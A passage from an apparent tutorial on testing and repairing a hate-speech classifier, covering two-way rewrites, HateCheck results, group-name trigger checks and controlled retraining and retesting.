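Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the correction no longer affects the comparison. This works if the rewriting model makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and if the effect of those changes doesn't depend on the feature being tested.

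Reber and colleagues also tried the method on a small DistilBERT classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. They measured whether a review's length affected its label, using sets of reviews that varied in how strongly length was linked to being positive. As this link grew stronger, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, but the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

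For the squeezebox post, the same editor would replace the nickname with the group's name and then put the nickname back. If the label changes to "biased" and then returns to "harmless", corrected spelling can't be the reason. This still wouldn't show whether the label changed because the group was named or because the slang was removed, since each edit changes both.

A second person who doesn't know how the classifier labelled the edits should check that each edited post is still biased and that only the intended feature has changed. In the automated experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, a language model flagged about 10% of the edits for changing more than one thing. About 10% also failed to reproduce when another model made the same edit in its own way, so it is worth having two people each write a version of every important edit.

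Even an edit that changes only one thing can correct the label for a bad reason. *HateCheck* (2020), a collection of 3,728 short test cases, includes harmless sentences that name a group, such as a remark about living with two of its members. Two fine-tuned BERT classifiers labelled only 20.6% and 58.7% of these sentences correctly. Classifiers like these might flag the squeezebox post once it contained the words "accordion players", even if they detected no hostility.

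The reviewers can check this by adding group names to 60 harmless posts that the classifier labels correctly. If the label changes to "biased" on 35 of them, the name alone is often enough to trigger it. If it changes on only three, the label probably depends on both the name and something hostile in the rest of the post. The irony explanation is doubtful in either case, but the classifier would need a different fix in each.

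### Repair and retest

If group names trigger the label by themselves, the developers can penalise the classifier for relying on them. Kennedy and colleagues did this with BERT, and the results supported their diagnosis that it relied too heavily on group names. The penalty wouldn't teach the classifier to recognise insinuations about unnamed groups, so the developers would also need training posts that contain such insinuations.

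If the classifier needs both a name and hostility, those extra training posts may be enough. The developers should include harmless posts that use the same nicknames, or the classifier may learn to flag "squeezebox" wherever it appears. *HateCheck* warns that training data added to fix one weakness can introduce new biases.

More training data of any kind might improve the classifier, so the repair needs a control too. The developers can train a second version with the same number of extra posts, chosen at random. They should train each version several times because results can vary a lot between runs.

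Reviewers should retest the classifier on posts that were not used in the diagnosis or the training. Test cases written for one weakness are useful, but passing them shows only that the classifier no longer has that weakness, so reviewers also need real posts, preferably from a later period or another website.

Suppose the original classifier misses 40% of new biased posts that name no group, a version trained with random extra posts misses 36%, and a version trained with extra insinuations misses 20%. Most of the improvement then comes from the kind of posts added rather than from having more of them, which supports the diagnosis. The developers should also compare how many harmless posts each version flags, because a classifier that flags more posts of every kind would also miss fewer biased ones.
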